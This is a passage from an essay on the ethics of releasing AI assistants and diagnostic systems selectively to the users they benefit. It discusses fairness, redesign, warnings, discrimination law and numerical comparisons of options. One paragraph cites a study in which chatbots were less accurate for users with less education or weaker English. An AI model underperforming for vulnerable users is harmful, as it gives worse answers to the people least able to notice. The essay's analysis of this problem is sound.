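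They argue that selective release creates duties to the excluded patients. The developer should tell these patients why it has left them out and when that will change, and should urgently gather the missing data, even if this costs more per person than it did for the majority. Health services should make it easier and cheaper for them to see a doctor. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, add in *Generalization* that excluded patients should get an equivalent standard of care from an expert clinician. They also warn that software designed to identify patients for whom a model is unreliable can itself fail on unusual patients, who need it most.

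### Disadvantage, equality and incentives

Dark-skinned melanoma patients already get later diagnoses and have worse outcomes. Past injustice may be one reason researchers have so little data on them. Selective release would help better-off patients first and could widen the gap.

Keeping the system from everyone would avoid this, but it would take a benefit from one group without giving anything to the other, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with an imaginary lung cancer program that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developer can catch more cancers in Black patients by flagging more of those with uncertain predictions for follow-up. If a gap remains, the developer could close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this would leave more white patients undiagnosed and help no Black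 patient. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests ruling out levelling down by combining equality between groups with a baseline for each group.

Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that disadvantaged people should have priority, but not absolute priority. They follow the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which holds that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it.

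A company that can sell to the majority has less reason to spend money on everyone else, and Vandersluis and Savulescu have less of an answer to this worry. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving a group out, and that the company carries out its plan to include that group.

Delay can therefore do more than level down, if it makes the company improve the system sooner. Suppose the exam provider could redesign its assistant to be worth 1 point per head when everyone has it, and would finish in a year if it could release nothing before then. Releasing the original selectively gains 0.54 points per head in that year, but each further year of waiting for the redesign loses 0.46 points per head. Selective release does more harm than good if it holds up the redesign by more than about 14 months.

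In *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) contrast selective deployment with "equitable deployment", which requires similar performance across groups. They doubt that the favoured group's benefit is usually as large as it seems, because developers measure it under the best conditions. They recommend a silent evaluation first, in which the system runs in a real clinic without affecting anyone's care.

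### Serving everyone with a safety net

In *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) propose releasing a system to everyone, with safeguards in clinical work for the groups it may serve badly. Staff would work alongside the AI, and the developer would keep improving it with data from real use.

England's health service already does something similar. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use DERM, a system that examines magnified photographs of suspicious skin lesions. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. For people with black or brown skin, a health professional must also review the case. DERM missed no cancers in the company's data on these patients, but the data included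 few such patients. Of two studies that reported skin type, one included nobody with black skin, and in the other 1% of participants had black skin.

The permission lasts three years. The company must confirm every year that it is gathering the missing evidence, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if it is not. These conditions give the company a much stronger incentive to gather the evidence than a vague promise to include everyone later would.

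A safety-net review by health service staff adds £8.20 to DERM's price of £30 per referral. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge a patient, which reduces the time DERM saves. Review may also be least reliable for patients with darker skin, who may need it most, since DERM's maker says that health professionals are less accurate on darker skin. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* warns that clinics serving poor or rural patients may lack the staff and systems for this kind of oversight, so strict requirements could keep AI out of the places that would benefit most.

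### Where the comparison with diagnosis breaks down

Chatbots can have the same fault as diagnostic systems. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Those models are out of date, but the medical arguments would apply almost unchanged to a current assistant with this fault. The developer could measure the errors, work on correcting them and protect the affected users in the meantime.

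The Kenyan adviser seems to have harmed some businesses in a different way, because owners who got similar advice used it differently. Making the advice equally accurate for everyone would not fix this. The provider would have a duty to find out how to change what excluded users do with the advice, which may be harder than collecting more photographs of skin.

Medical safeguards would also miss this kind of harm. A doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it, but when a student copies a correct answer, a teacher reviewing the chat would find no error, although the student has learned nothing. To detect the harm, the teacher would have to test the student without the assistant. A silent evaluation would not detect it either, because an assistant that nobody uses has no effect on learning.

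The cases also differ in how many people stand to gain. In both medical cases, they far outnumber those left out, so delay loses a great deal of benefit. In the exam case, only 30% of users gain, and they gain only a few marks. Withholding the assistant from everyone therefore loses much less benefit there, and serving the wrong people by mistake does relatively more harm.

### Serving people who already do well

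A rule based on the Kenyan results would give business advice only to the more successful owners. The argument against levelling down supports such a rule only if it leaves the excluded owners no worse off. Treating women with breast cancer better meets that condition because it does not harm men with the disease, but business advice may not, since a shop that follows good advice may take customers from the shop next door.

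Exams can work in the same way. An excluded student keeps the same mark but falls behind any served student who was less than 4 points below them and gains 4. If marks decide who gets a university place, some excluded students will lose theirs. Withholding the assistant from everyone then protects these students, so it is no longer levelling down. The medical argument fits better when people don't compete, such as when they learn a language for pleasure.

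Giving priority to the worse off can favour changing the assistant even without competition. Suppose half of the users are strong and gain 1 point each from the current version, while a redesign would give every user 0.4 points. Serving only the strong users gives an average of 0.5 points per user, against 0.4 for the redesign. But the redesign is better if a point for a weak user counts more than 1.5 times as much as a point for a strong one. Whatever the weight, serving only the strong users is better than serving nobody, as long as the weak users lose nothing when the strong ones have access.

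An equivalent service would also cost more to provide here. Excluded patients can still see a doctor, but the alternative for a Kenyan business owner might be a training guide of the kind that rarely changes anything, and a human mentor would cost far more than a chatbot. A provider that can't offer excluded users anything useful has a weaker case for selective access, especially if it is a public body. The objection about disadvantage does not apply when the weaker users gain, as they may have at Alibaba.

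### Adults who want access anyway

Refusing adults an assistant for their own good is paternalism. The best argument for it here is that people often can't tell when an assistant is harming them, as with the software developers in METR's first trial.

But the provider doesn't know what is best for each person either. In the exam case, it turns away 60 people who would have gained, and it judges everyone by a single outcome. A student who would happily give up three marks for a free evening is not making a mistake, and the provider has no obvious right to overrule that choice. An employer has more say over the tools its staff use for work, and a school has a duty to its pupils that a company selling to adults does not have to its customers. Stricter rules for minors, such as those chatbot companies enforce with age checks, are easier to defend for similar reasons.

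A warning would correct the misunderstanding and still let people choose whether to use the assistant. The exam provider could tell each of the 620 people outside the favourable group, "People with your test score lost 2.3 points on average." Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest something similar for patients, who could see the error rates for their own group and decide whether to rely on the system.

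This policy does better than serving nobody only if at least 62.5% of the 620 stay away, assuming those who heed the warning are typical of the group. If all 60 gainers know to ignore the warning, about 54% of the other 560 still have to heed it. Too few people may do so. In the fraction experiments, where nobody gave such a warning, only 12% of people with the assistant chose not to use it. A provider should test the warning in a trial before relying on it. For adults who bear a small loss themselves, though, a warning seems more respectful than a refusal. Refusal is easier to justify when the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse.

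### Discrimination law

A rule that selects users by race or sex may be illegal, and so may one that selects by something correlated with them, such as earlier marks. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for cases where a neutral rule unintentionally disadvantages a protected group more than others.

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, as many schools and hospitals do. The Department of Justice (2025) removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (Mitropoulos and Hildonen, 2026) reports that the education department did the same on 24 July 2026, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that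 the health department did so that day too.

A college that serves only students with high earlier marks therefore faces less risk from these federal regulators than before, even if its rule turns away far more Black students than white ones. Mitropoulos and Hildonen expect a legal challenge to the education rule and note that state civil rights laws and federal employment law still apply. Employers have particular reason for caution, because the employment law also covers disparate impact.

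Writing race into the rule is riskier because it is intentional discrimination. The use of race has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. A public hospital that offered a skin app only to light-skinned patients would probably face this test, even if Vandersluis and Savulescu's ethical argument for doing so is right. Choosing a neutral trait to keep out a racial group would also be intentional discrimination.

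European Union law can prohibit discrimination even when it is unintended. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This applies to education, employment, and goods and services offered to the public. Other directives protect traits such as sex, age and disability, though not all in the same areas. Good trial evidence that the assistant makes the excluded users worse off would help a provider justify its rule. But if a redesign worked for everyone, the provider would find it harder to argue that excluding people was necessary.

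### Selection compared with the alternatives

A provider can compare its options by asking what share of the gains each one keeps and what share of the losses it leaves. In the exam case, the gains come to 1.2 points per head and the losses to 2.1, so

value = 1.2 × share of gains kept − 2.1 × share of losses left

| Option | Gains kept | Losses left | Points per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100% | 100% | −0.90 |
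| Halve everyone's use, if effects shrink in proportion | 50% | 50% | −0.45 |
| Redesign that removes 90% of gains and losses alike | 10% | 10% | −0.09 |
| No release | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Selective access with 80% accuracy | 80% | 20% | +0.54 |
| Redesign that keeps 80% of gains and removes 80% of losses | 80% | 20% | +0.54 |

The last two options are worth the same on average, but the redesign turns nobody away, so it is the better choice if the costs are similar. However, a redesign can remove the benefit along with the harm. In the Turkish trial, the hint-only tutor removed most of the harm but did not improve exam scores.

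A limit on use is worthwhile only if it cuts harmful use more than helpful use. A daily time limit might do this if the harm comes mainly from heavy use. For students who copy answers, hiding the full answer until they have tried the problem would make more sense.

Training could do even better if how people use the assistant is what separates those who gain from those who lose. To match the selective rule, it would have to succeed with 206 of the 700 losers if it turned them into people who gain 4 points, or with 480 if it only stopped their losses. Even reaching 206 may be optimistic, since more than half of the college students told to use ChatGPT for a quiz did not follow the instruction.

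The choice between selection and redesign depends on how much effects differ between users and how well the provider can predict them. The next table shows how accurate a selection rule has to be to match a redesign for everyone. It assumes that 30% of users gain, as in the exam case, and that the rule is equally accurate for users who gain and users who lose.

| Average effect of the redesign | Gainers +2, losers −1.5 | Gainers +4, losers −3 | Gainers +8, losers −6 |
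|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no release) | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| +0.3 | 82% | 73% | 68% |
| +0.6 | 100% | 82% | 73% |
| +0.9 | Impossible | 91% | 77% |

Selective access is the better choice when the assistant's effects differ greatly between users and the provider can predict those differences well before giving access. When the differences are large but hard to predict, redesign and training are better because neither requires the provider to know who would be harmed. When the differences are small, even a perfect rule for selecting users gains little, and a modest redesign can do more good. If no group clearly gains and no redesign has shown a benefit, the provider should not release the assistant. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* similarly would allow risky medical videos only after a narrower scope, stronger safeguards and a controlled pilot.

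A redesigned assistant would also need a trial, possibly a larger one than the confirmatory trial for the favourable group, which needs about 2,100 people. Showing that the redesign beats the original by 1.5 points would take about 1,900 people, but it could do that and still be harmful. Showing that it raises marks by 0.6 points compared with no access would take about 11,700.

The provider can also combine the two approaches, giving the original assistant to the favourable group and a hint-only version to everyone else. If the hints were worth 0.2 points to each of the other 620 people, the total would rise from 0.54 to 0.66 points per head. Everyone would get some version of the assistant, which answers part of the fairness objection, although people outside the favourable group might still resent getting the weaker one.
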